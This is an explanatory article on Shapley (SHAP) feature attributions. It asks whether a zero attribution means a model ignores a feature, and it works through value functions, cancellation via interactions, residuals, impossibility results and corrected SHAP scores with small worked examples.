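# Does a zero Shapley attribution mean that a model ignores the feature?

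## Shapley attributions and what it means to depend on a feature

A Shapley attribution measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. For example, a bank's model might compute a credit score from an applicant's income, debts and age. Shapley attributions split the difference between that score and the average score into one part for each feature. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the attributions their usual name in machine learning, SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations).

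People who build or audit models often take a zero or near-zero attribution as a sign that the model ignores the feature. They then drop the column, or report that a protected attribute such as sex plays no part in the decision. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) cites work that uses SHAP in biology, geoscience, medicine and physics, and notes that practitioners now routinely rank and discard features by their average absolute SHAP value. Whether a zero justifies treating a feature as ignored depends on which version of the Shapley value was used, which inputs have the zero, and what "ignores" means.

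### The Shapley formula

Write the model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with $d$ features into a number. For any set $S$ of features, let $v_S(x)$ be the prediction one would expect from knowing only the features in $S$. This $v$ is the value function. With every feature known it equals $f(x)$, and with none known it equals some starting value $v_\emptyset$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

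$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-v_S(x)\bigr).$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the expected prediction when $i$ is revealed, taken over all $d!$ orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, since those features can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways. The weights add up to one. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each of the two features that could be the only one before it, and 1/3 when it comes last.

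With two features only two terms remain. Writing $v_1$ for $v_{\{1\}}$ and $v_{12}$ for $v_{\{1,2\}}$,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(v_1-v_\emptyset)+\tfrac12\,(v_{12}-v_2).$$

Suppose the expected prediction is 10 with no features known, 16 with feature 1 known, 12 with feature 2 known and 20 with both known. Feature 1 adds 6 when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 7. Feature 2 adds 2 or 4, so its attribution is 3. The two attributions sum to 10, the difference between the prediction and the starting value. The formula guarantees that the attributions sum to this difference for any number of features.

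Practitioners score each feature over a whole dataset by averaging its absolute attribution over many inputs. This aggregate score is $E\,|\phi_i(X)|$, where $X$ is a random input from the data. The absolute value keeps a positive attribution at one input from offsetting a negative one at another, but terms within a single attribution can still offset each other.

### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

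Most models need a value for every feature, so "the prediction from knowing only $S$" requires a rule for filling in the rest. The table lists the three rules that matter here. In it, $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$, and $(x_S, X_{\bar S})$ is a mixed input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the others from a random draw $X$.

| Version | Value function $v_S(x)$ | How it fills in the unknown features |
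|---|---|---|
| Interventional | $E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$ | From their joint distribution, regardless of the known ones |
| Conditional | $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | From their distribution given the known ones |
| Baseline | $f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$ | From one fixed reference input $b$ |

The interventional version is also called "marginal", and the conditional one "observational". Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare the three value functions in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and point out that the interventional and conditional ones agree only when the features are independent.

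A small invented dataset illustrates the difference. A model predicts house prices from the number of bedrooms and the floor area, which is grouped into bands numbered from smallest to largest. The two features are correlated, and the bedroom count and band number never differ by more than one. A filled circle marks one of the thirteen combinations that occur in the data, all equally often. An open circle marks a combination of values that each occur, but never in the same house. A dot marks an input that the model would accept even though at least one of its values never occurs.

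```
area band
   6 |  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
   5 |  ○  ○  ○  ●  ●  ·
   4 |  ○  ○  ●  ●  ●  ·
   3 |  ○  ●  ●  ●  ○  ·
   2 |  ●  ●  ●  ○  ○  ·
   1 |  ●  ●  ○  ○  ○  ·
     +-------------------
        1  2  3  4  5  6   bedrooms
```

Let the model be $f = 100 + 50\cdot\text{bedrooms} + 30\cdot\text{area}$, in thousands, and take the house with one bedroom in band 1. Each rule estimates the model's output from the bedroom count alone. The interventional rule averages over all five area bands in their overall proportions, so the average band is 3 and the expected price is 240. This includes evaluating the model on a one-bedroom house in band 5, which no one has ever seen. The conditional rule averages only over bands 1 and 2, where the one-bedroom houses are, and gives 195. The baseline rule with the reference house (3, 3) evaluates the model once, at one bedroom and band 3, and also gives 240,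 because the reference band happens to equal the average band. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, draw the same contrast for two correlated bell-shaped features, where the conditional samples stay inside the cloud of data and the interventional samples spread outside it.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so they approximated them by assuming independent features, which amounts to using the interventional rule. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, then argued that the approximation was in fact the right concept. Their reason is that changing a program's input is an intervention on the program, however the features are related in the world, so the unknown inputs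 should keep their usual distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the interventional version as more widely used in practice. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) is the main defence of the baseline version. The baseline and interventional versions are closely related, because averaging the baseline value function over reference inputs drawn at random from the data gives the interventional value function.

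### Four senses of "ignores"

A model ignores feature $i$ on a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that differ only in feature $i$ get the same prediction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this as their criterion for discarding a feature. Whether a model ignores a feature depends on the set, and four choices of set come up in practice.

The narrowest set contains a single input and its alternatives, which are the inputs produced by changing feature $i$ alone to other values that it takes in the data. For bedrooms, this is one horizontal row of the picture, up to five bedrooms. The next is the data support, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce, shown as the thirteen filled circles. The extended support contains every combination of values that each occur in the data, so it includes all twenty-five circles, filled and open. The widest set is the whole input space,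 which also includes the dots.

Three variations on the house model separate them.

- One model adds 50 per bedroom only in area band 3 or above. It ignores bedrooms for a house in band 1 and all that house's alternatives, but not on the data support.
- Another looks only at the area, except that it adds 200 to a five-bedroom house in band 1. No such house exists in the data. This model ignores bedrooms on the data support and not on the extended support. It does not ignore bedrooms for a real one-bedroom house in band 1 either, because changing that house's bedroom count to five raises the prediction.
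- A model that looks at the area alone until the bedroom count reaches six ignores bedrooms on the whole extended support, and still contains a rule about bedrooms.

If a model ignores a feature on the whole input space, it also ignores it on the extended support, and therefore on the data support and along every row. Ignoring the feature along a single row or on the data support does not imply ignoring it on the extended support or the whole input space.

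A model can ignore a feature on the data support simply because that feature never varies on its own in the data. If the bedroom count always equalled the area band, the filled circles would form a diagonal, and no two of them would differ in only one feature. Every model would then ignore both bedrooms and area on the data support, although one could drop either column but generally not both.

Different tasks call for different senses of dependence. Someone who wants to delete a column and keep the same predictions on realistic inputs needs to know that the model doesn't depend on that feature on the data support. Certifying that the program contains no rule about sex requires checking the whole input space. Interventional attributions for inputs on the extended support can't establish this, because the interventional rule never evaluates the model outside the extended support. They would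 be the same for the six-bedroom model as for a model with no bedroom rule. The conditional rule, applied to real data points, evaluates the model only on the data support.

In the extended distribution, which goes with the extended support, each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. One-bedroom houses make up 2/13 of the data, and so do houses in band 5. The combination has probability zero in the data but probability 4/169, or about 2.4%, in the extended distribution. The interventional rule fills in unknown features slightly differently. It makes them independent of the known features but keeps the dependence among the unknown ones. With two features, the two methods differ only in $v_\emptyset$, where both features are unknown.

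Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define three similar versions of what they call functional irrelevance, which they distinguish from statistical, risk-based and causal irrelevance. The global version applies to the whole input space. In the local version, the prediction does not respond to the feature in some small neighbourhood of $x$, and in the pointwise version, the derivative at $x$ is zero. Shapley attributions are a poor guide to local or pointwise irrelevance. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that an attribution depends on the coordinates of $x$ and not on how the model behaves in the neighbourhood of $x$, so it has no particular relation to the gradient. A feature can have a large attribution at an input even if the model is flat around that input.

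### The null-player property and its converse

Shapley's axioms give a zero share to any player who contributes nothing. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the original wording, which is about groups. If players outside a group $T$ never change what any coalition earns, then the members of $T$ share exactly $v(T)$, the amount $T$ earns, among themselves. Adding one outsider to $T$ produces a larger group that meets the same condition and earns the same amount, so the outsider's share must be zero.

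Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists this consequence as the Dummy axiom: if $v_{S\cup\{i\}}=v_S$ for every set $S$, then $\phi_i=0$. We call it the null-player property. It holds because every bracket in the Shapley formula is then zero, and SHAP values inherit it from the formula. Lundberg and Lee's "missingness" is a different property, which covers features absent from the input being explained.

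The property is about the value function $v$, and users care about the model $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi insist on keeping the two apart, with good reason. For the interventional version the step from one to the other is safe. If $f$ ignores feature $i$ on the extended support, then swapping $x_i$ for a random draw $X_i$ changes no prediction, so

$$v_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)=E[f(x_S,x_i,X_{\text{rest}})]=E[f(x_S,X_i,X_{\text{rest}})]=v_S(x)$$

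for every $S$, and the attribution is zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), recommend the interventional version for explaining a model on exactly this ground: only features that the model uses get credit. Under the conditional version the step fails, and a feature that the model never uses can pick up credit from a correlated one.

So a nonzero interventional attribution proves something. It proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere on the extended support.

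A zero is different. The null-player property runs from "the feature changes nothing" to "the attribution is zero". Reading a zero as proof that the model ignores the feature requires the converse, and the converse is a separate claim which none of Shapley's axioms contains. Sarpong and Commey keep the two directions apart in their list of axioms, with "dummy" for the first and "sensitivity" for the requirement that a feature that changes the prediction receive a nonzero attribution. (The terms are not stable: Janzing and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the null-player direction.)

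The two-feature numbers from earlier show why the converse does not follow automatically. If $v_\emptyset=10$, $v_1=16$ and $v_2=12$ stay the same but the prediction is 6 instead of 20, feature 1 raises the expected prediction by 6 when it comes first and lowers it by 6 when it comes second, so its attribution is zero. With $d$ features, a zero attribution is a single equation in $2^{d-1}$ differences, which holds if they are all zero but can also hold if they cancel.

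### Splitting a prediction into components

Cancellation is easier to follow after separating what a feature does alone from what it does jointly with others. For each set $S$, define the component

$$f_S(x)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_T(x).$$

This is the part of the prediction due jointly to the features in $S$, after subtracting the parts due to proper subsets of $S$. For two features, $f_1=v_1-v_\emptyset$ is the main effect of feature 1, and $f_{12}=v_{12}-v_1-v_2+v_\emptyset$ is the interaction. All the components, including $f_\emptyset=v_\emptyset$, add up to $f(x)$. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends, and combinatorialists call them a Möbius inverse.

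The attribution of a feature is then

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(x)}{|S|}.$$

The Shapley value divides each component equally among the features in it. To see why, treat each component as a separate game whose value is $f_S(x)$ when all the features in $S$ are present and 0 otherwise. The features in $S$ are interchangeable, so they split this value equally, while the other features are null players and get 0. Shapley values are additive across games, so adding up a feature's shares of all the components gives its Shapley value. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the identity for any value function with $v_{\{1,\dots,d\}}=f$ in which $v_S$ depends only on the features in $S$, which covers all three versions here. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, derive it for the interventional version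 from a condition on the components rather than from game theory.

Their example of the identity uses the model $f=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. Averaging out the unknown features gives $f_1=x_1-0.6$ and $f_{12}=2x_1x_2+0.6$. At the input $(1,-0.7)$, the main effect of feature 1 is 0.4 and the interaction is $-0.8$. The attribution to feature 1 is its main effect plus half of the interaction, $0.4-0.4=0$. Yet with $x_2$ held at $-0.7$, the prediction is $-0.4x_1-0.7$, so any change to $x_1$ changes it. The attribution is therefore zero although the model does not ignore feature 1 in even the narrowest of the four senses.

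For the interventional version, a model ignores feature $i$ on the extended support exactly when every component containing $i$ is zero at every point there. If the model ignores $i$, these components are zero by the null-player argument. Conversely, if they are all zero, $f$ is a sum of terms that do not involve $x_i$. A zero attribution at one input is a much weaker condition, since it requires only that a weighted sum of these components be zero at that input. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if the interventional attribution of $i$ is zero at every point of the extended support, the model ignores $i$ there.

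### A linear model

Linear models have no interactions, so nothing can cancel, and they still produce zeros for features with large weights. Take $f(x)=w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$. Under the interventional rule, each unknown feature enters through its average:

$$v_S(x)=w_0+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_jE[X_j].$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $w_iE[X_i]$ by $w_ix_i$, whichever features came before it. Every bracket in the Shapley formula therefore has the same value, the weights add up to one, and

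$$\phi_i(x)=w_i\,(x_i-E[X_i]).$$

Lundberg and Lee state this result for independent features, as do Kumar and colleagues, who write out the derivation. The interventional version does not require independence, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the features are correlated.

In the house data, the average number of bedrooms is 3 and the weight is 50. Every three-bedroom house, a group that accounts for three of the thirteen combinations, gets an attribution of zero for its bedrooms. The model still depends on bedrooms as much for these houses as for any others, and removing one bedroom lowers the predicted price by 50,000. The zero is correct because the attribution explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction. Janzing and colleagues make the same point when they write that a feature at its mean does not contribute to the deviation from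 the mean. But the zero doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. The aggregate score, about 54,000, is a better guide here because the other houses have bedroom counts away from the average.

If the attribution is zero at every data point, then $w_i(x_i-E[X_i])$ is zero for every value the feature takes, so either $w_i=0$ or the feature never varies. In both cases the model ignores the feature on the data support and on the extended support. In the second case the model may still depend on the feature elsewhere in the input space, because a feature that is constant in the data can have any weight, and a nonzero weight changes the output when the feature takes a new value.

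The same reasoning applies to any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_d(x_d)$, even if those functions are very jagged. Bordt and von Luxburg show that interventional attributions recover such a model exactly, even when the features depend on each other, so that $\phi_i(x)=g_i(x_i)-E[g_i(X_i)]$. This is zero at every data point only if $g_i$ is constant over the values that occur. In an additive model, a single zero may therefore mean very little, but if the attribution is zero across all the data, the model ignores the feature on the extended support. This inference can fail only if the model contains interactions between features.

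## A zero at one prediction: a tree whose deciding feature scores zero

Interactions can make a feature's attribution zero at an input where the feature matters. In the earlier example, $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, both features affected the prediction at the input in question. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) analyses a starker case, a small regression tree in which the feature with attribution zero (a score of zero, for short) determines the prediction by itself.

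The tree has two features, each equal to 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely. The features are therefore independent, so the interventional and conditional versions give the same attributions.

```
             x1 = 1 ?
            /        \
          no          yes
          /             \
      x2 = 1 ?       predict 1
      /      \
    no        yes
    /           \
predict -1/2   predict 3/2
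```

At the input (1, 1) the prediction is 1, and changing feature 2 alone leaves it at 1. Changing feature 1 alone raises it to 3/2, and changing both features lowers it to −1/2. The prediction therefore changes only if feature 1 changes.

The Shapley calculation starts from the average prediction, which is 3/4. Knowing only that $x_1=1$ gives an expected prediction of 1. Knowing only that $x_2=1$ gives 5/4, the average of 3/2 and 1.

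| Order of revealing | Change from feature 1 | Change from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 3/4 → 1, or +1/4 | 1 → 1, or 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 5/4 → 1, or −1/4 | 3/4 → 5/4, or +1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

Revealing feature 1 raises the expected prediction to 1 if it is revealed first and lowers it to 1 if it is revealed second. The two changes cancel, so feature 2 gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Feature 1 has a main effect of 1/4, and the interaction is −1/2. Feature 1 is assigned half the interaction, which cancels its main effect.

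The terms can also cancel without forming equal pairs. Létoffé and colleagues give a second tree, with three features, in which feature 1 again determines the prediction by itself. Feature 1's four contributions are −5/12, −2/3, +1/2 and +1/2, and their sum, weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, is also zero. Feature 3, which cannot change the prediction while feature 1 keeps its value, scores −1/2.

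*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a family of these two-feature trees, with $f(0,0)=1-6\alpha$ and $f(0,1)=1+2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any nonzero number. The tree above has $\alpha=1/4$. At (1, 1), feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores $\alpha$, so feature 2's score can be arbitrarily large while feature 1's stays at zero.

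Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, explain the recipe: parts of the input space with no bearing on the prediction still enter the expected values, so a designer can tune the model there until a score vanishes. For any model of two uniform binary features, the score of feature 1 at (1, 1) works out to

$$\phi_1(1,1)=\tfrac18\bigl(3f(1,1)+f(1,0)-3f(0,1)-f(0,0)\bigr).$$

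For any values of the other three predictions, exactly one value of $f(0,0)$ makes this zero. But $f(0,0)$ does not affect how the prediction changes when someone changes a single feature of the input (1, 1).

### Many value functions share the same scores

Cancellation is possible because the Shapley formula reduces the value function to fewer numbers. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets of features, and so $2^d$ values $v_S(x)$ at one input. Fixing the starting value $v_\emptyset$ leaves $2^d-1$ free values, from which the formula produces only $d$ scores. Fixing those scores as well still leaves $2^d-1-d$ degrees of freedom, which is one for two features, four for three and 1,013 for ten.

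With uniform binary features this freedom belongs to the models themselves, because every choice of the $2^d$ values comes from exactly one model. For example, compare the tree with a model that uses only feature 2:

| Input | Tree | Model that uses only feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Scores at (1, 1) | 0 and 1/4 | 0 and 1/4 |

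Both models predict 1 at (1, 1), have an average prediction of 3/4, and give the features the same scores. But from that input, feature 1 is the only feature that can change the tree's prediction on its own, while the other model ignores feature 1 everywhere.

A feature's score is zero when the value function satisfies one linear equation, but the feature contributes nothing only when the value function satisfies $2^{d-1}$ equations, one for each subset of the other features. So with more than one feature, the value functions where it contributes nothing form a lower-dimensional subspace of those that give it a zero score.

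In practice, though, most zeros may not come from cancellation, because training does not draw value functions at random. A tree-growing algorithm often leaves a feature out altogether, and contributions with many decimal places rarely cancel exactly. The likelihood of cancellation depends on the kind of model, and you can't tell from a zero score at one input whether the model ignores the feature or its contributions cancelled.

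### Shapley residuals

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, propose reporting some of the lost information next to the score. Their opening example is a model that decides university admissions from gender and department alone:

$$f(g,d)=g+d-2gd,$$

where $g=-1$ for men and $g=1$ otherwise, the two departments are $d=1$ and $d=-1$, and the university admits applicants with $f>0$. Suppose gender and department are independent and both values of each are equally common. An applicant with $g=1$ and $d=1$ gets $f=0$ and a rejection. A man applying to the same department gets $f=2$ and a place. Yet gender scores zero for the rejected applicant: revealing it first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and revealing it after the department lowers the output from 1 to 0. The department scores zero for the same reason. An auditor who read the zero as "gender played no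 part" would miss a decision that turned on gender.

The Shapley residual measures how far a feature is from contributing the same amount to every set. The sets of features are the corners of a cube in $d$ dimensions, with an edge wherever adding one feature turns one set into another. Each edge that adds feature $i$ is labeled with the contribution $v_{S\cup\{i\}}-v_S$, and every other edge with 0. A least-squares fit then assigns a number to each corner, with 0 at the empty set, so that the differences along the edges are as close as possible to the labels. The number at the full set is the Shapley value of $i$, and the mismatches between the labels and the fitted differences form the residual.

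For feature 1 of the tree, the labels are +1/4 and −1/4 on its own two edges and 0 on the others. The best fit assigns 1/8 to the sets {1} and {2}, and 0 to the empty and full sets. It misses the label on each of the four edges by 1/8, so the residual has length 1/4. A residual that large with a score of zero is a clear sign of cancellation. But feature 2 has a residual of the same length, because with two features the residual depends only on their shared interaction. The residual therefore cannot show which feature decides the prediction.

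If a feature's score and residual are both zero, all its contributions at that input are zero, which rules out cancellation. But the model may still use the feature. For the three-bedroom houses in the linear price model, the score for bedrooms is zero, and so is the residual, because a linear model has no interactions. The price still depends on bedrooms.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues also show that nonzero scores are ambiguous in the same way. At the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean zero, every feature has a score of 1 in both $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$. But a small increase in $x_2$ raises the output twice as much in the second model. The residuals are all zero in the first model, while those for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero in the second.

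### Inferring local behaviour from scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem about this ambiguity. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, as Shapley values are. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' attributions. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions can fail to beat random guessing. This includes inferring how the prediction responds to changes near the input and whether the model relies on a feature that it should not use.

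The two models in the table above show how such a result can arise. Suppose an auditor uses a rule to decide, from the scores at (1, 1), whether changing feature 1 alone would change the prediction. The scores are identical for both models, so the rule must give the same answer for both or, if it involves chance, the same probability of "yes". It is therefore as likely to flag the other model wrongly as to flag the tree correctly, which is no better than guessing.

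The theorem depends on the richness condition. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, the score is $w_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, and its sign reveals the direction of the feature's effect at any input where the feature is not at its average. Richness allows the model to change far from the input while staying the same nearby, as the formula for two binary features shows. The theorem shows that attributions can fail this badly, but not that they do so on most trained models. For a question about local behaviour, changing the feature and running the model again is more direct.

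### Logical relevance

The statement "feature 1 settles the prediction" has an exact counterpart in logic. A set of features is sufficient at an input $x$ if every input that agrees with $x$ on those features gets the same prediction as $x$. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant at $x$ if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For models with real-valued outputs, the user chooses a tolerance and counts two predictions as the same if they differ by no more than that.

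In the tree at (1, 1), the only minimal sufficient set is {1}, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that one could alter to change the prediction (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*).

Relevance at one input lies between two earlier senses of dependence in strength. If changing a feature alone can change the prediction at $x$, the feature is relevant at $x$. If the feature is relevant at $x$, the model depends on it somewhere in the input space. Neither converse holds. The tree is a counterexample to the second, because feature 2 is irrelevant at (1, 1) but the model uses it whenever $x_1=0$.

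A feature can also be relevant at an input where changing it alone does not change the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) contains an example with three binary features. The classifier returns the value of feature 2 when $x_1=1$ and the value of feature 3 when $x_1=0$, so feature 1 acts as a switch. At the input (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant. The switch scores zero, while features 2 and 3 score 3/8 and 1/8. Flipping the switch has no effect at this input because features 2 and 3 are equal, but it changes the prediction at (1, 1, 0), where they differ. This zero is less misleading than the tree's because flipping the switch does leave this prediction unchanged, though it would still be a mistake to conclude that the classifier has no switch.

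### How often relevant features score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva searched all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features, with all inputs equally likely. In 7,800 of them (11.9%), a relevant feature scores zero for at least one input. They counted 43,008 such cases across the 1,048,576 pairs of a function and an input, so at most about 4% of pairs are affected.

They also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with six to ten binary features and checked all 3,200 possible inputs. No relevant feature scored zero on any input. The trees were small, but the contrast suggests exact cancellation is less common in trained classifiers than among all possible functions.

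*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for every odd number of features from three up, some Boolean function has a relevant feature with score zero. The construction starts with any non-constant Boolean function of $m$ features, then adds a copy that reads $m$ new features and a switch that selects between the original and the copy. The switch is relevant but scores zero at an input where both blocks of features have the same values and the prediction is 1.

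The switch scores zero by symmetry. Suppose we already know a set $A$ of features in the original's block and a set $B$ in the copy's. Let $g(A)$ and $g(B)$ be the expected outputs of the original and the copy. Without the switch, the expected prediction is the average of the two. If the switch selects the copy, revealing it changes the expected prediction by $\tfrac12(g(B)-g(A))$. Exchanging the roles of the two blocks gives a set of the same size, and therefore the same weight, with the opposite contribution, so all the contributions cancel. The switch is still relevant, because knowing that it selects the copy, together with enough of the copy's features, guarantees the prediction.

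The construction yields at least $2^{2^{(n-1)/2}}-2$ functions of $n$ features. For seven features, that is at least 254 of the $2^{128}$ Boolean functions, so the theorem shows that examples exist at every such size but gives little information about how common they are. In all the constructed functions, as in the three-feature classifier, flipping the switch at the chosen input does not change the output.

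Huang and Marques-Silva found a similar case in a decision tree they adapted from a 2020 study of meningitis diagnosis. The tree has nine features and 768 possible inputs. At two of these inputs, the patient's zone of residence (rural, peri-urban or urban) is relevant but scores zero. One minimal sufficient set at these inputs combines zone with age, seizures and headache. But petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, guarantee the prediction on their own, so changing only the zone would not change the prediction.

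### Continuous and smooth models

Trees and Boolean functions jump from one value to another, and one might hope that zeros like these disappear in smoother models. Létoffé and colleagues show that they do not. They construct a model on the square where both features run uniformly and independently from 0 to 2. It satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how fast the prediction can change as the input moves. With $\alpha=1/4$, their formula simplifies to

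$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1 & x_1\le1,\ x_2\le1\\ 2x_1-1 & x_1\ge1,\ x_2\le1\\ x_1+7(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1\le1,\ x_2\ge1\\ x_1+(x_1-1)(2-x_2) & x_1\ge1,\ x_2\ge1.\end{cases}$$

The expected predictions at (1, 1) are the same as in the tree, and so are the scores, 0 and 1/4. When $x_1=1$, the prediction is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. With $x_2$ held at 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 3 as $x_1$ increases from 0 to 2. Everywhere on the square, raising $x_1$ by any amount raises the prediction by at least that amount. So a feature can have a strong effect in the same direction at every input and still score zero at one of them.

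Létoffé and colleagues remove the creases where the model's pieces meet. They replace the function in a thin strip around each crease with a polynomial that matches the neighbouring pieces and keeps the same averages. Polynomials of higher degree can match any number of derivatives, so the model can be made as smooth as desired while its scores stay misleading.

If the features are independent and $f$ is continuous on a square like this one, every feature scores zero at some input, however heavily the model relies on it. Independence gives every $v_S(X)$ the same average over the data, $E[f(X)]$, so each feature's score averages to zero. The scores are also continuous because $f$ is. A continuous score that averages to zero can't be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, so it must equal zero somewhere. The three-bedroom houses were an example in a linear model. The construction goes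 further by giving an input where the feature that decides the prediction scores zero and the other feature gets all the credit.

### Whether relevance is the right test

One can object that these examples compare two different quantities. Logical relevance depends on which feature values guarantee a prediction at one input, while a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. On this view, one need not be zero whenever the other is.

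Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this objection, one of several to their earlier reports. They answer that a score can't be sensibly interpreted if a crucial feature can get zero while a feature with no role in the prediction gets the largest score. They also cite advocates of the method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised in a 2010 paper that if a feature influences the output in any way, its contribution will show it. That paper helped to introduce Shapley explanations of classifiers.

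The objection is right about what the scores measure. At (1, 1) the tree's prediction is 1/4 above average, and the scores divide that difference between the features. Learning feature 1 raises the expected prediction in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so its score is correctly zero. The search results also support the view that the scores measure something other than relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva found that 99.67% of the four-feature Boolean functions have an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score at some input. Those nonzero scores don't violate the null-player property, because an irrelevant feature can still change the value function, as feature 2 of the tree does.

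But this defence gives up the claim users rely on, that a zero means the model ignores the feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko promise the same thing in other words. The tree refutes it without any appeal to logical relevance, because changing feature 1 changes the prediction even though its score is zero.

### Scores that cannot cancel

The weights in the Shapley formula are all positive, so if none of a feature's contributions is negative, the feature scores zero only if every contribution is zero. This suggests choosing a value function that never falls as features are added.

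Létoffé and colleagues use a value function based on sufficiency, where $v_S(x)=1$ if the features in $S$ are sufficient to guarantee the prediction at $x$, and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1. The Shapley value of a feature is then the share of orders in which adding that feature makes the set sufficient. Shapley and Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voters' power, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

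The results are called corrected SHAP scores. A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant at that input. If the feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, revealing it after the rest of the set completes the guarantee, so its score is positive. Conversely, if revealing the feature ever completes a guarantee, some minimal sufficient set contains it. At (1, 1), the tree's corrected scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. In the classifier with the switch, they are 1/6 for the switch, 2/3 for feature 2 and 1/6 for feature 3.

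The same principle sometimes makes an ordinary interventional zero informative. Suppose the prediction never falls as feature $i$ rises, whatever the other features are. At an input where $i$ has its highest value in the data, replacing that value with a random draw cannot raise the prediction, so no contribution of $i$ is negative. A score of zero at this single input then means that the model ignores $i$ on the data support, at least if the data take finitely many values. This conclusion does not apply to the continuous model above because its zero occurs at $x_1=1$, the middle of the range.

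Exact corrected scores take a lot of computation, and Létoffé and colleagues report that no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Their tool, nuSHAP, draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a guarantee. An irrelevant feature never does, so its estimate is always zero. But as Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge, a relevant feature can also get an estimate of zero if it doesn't complete a guarantee in any sampled order. In their tests, they set the sampling error to at most 0.0015 with probability 98.5%. With 14 features, a relevant feature can have a true score as low as 1/24,024, far below that tolerance. An estimate of zero therefore suggests that the corrected score is small, but doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant.

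The other difficulty is checking sufficiency, which is fast for some models, including decision trees, but infeasible for many complex ones. For those, nuSHAP checks a sample of inputs and accepts a set as sufficient unless some sampled input matches $x$ on the set but gets a different prediction. This takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features. The check can wrongly accept a set if the sample contains no counterexample. If a sample from the tree contained only inputs with $x_1=1$, every prediction in it would be 1, the empty set would pass as sufficient, and feature 1 would score zero again.

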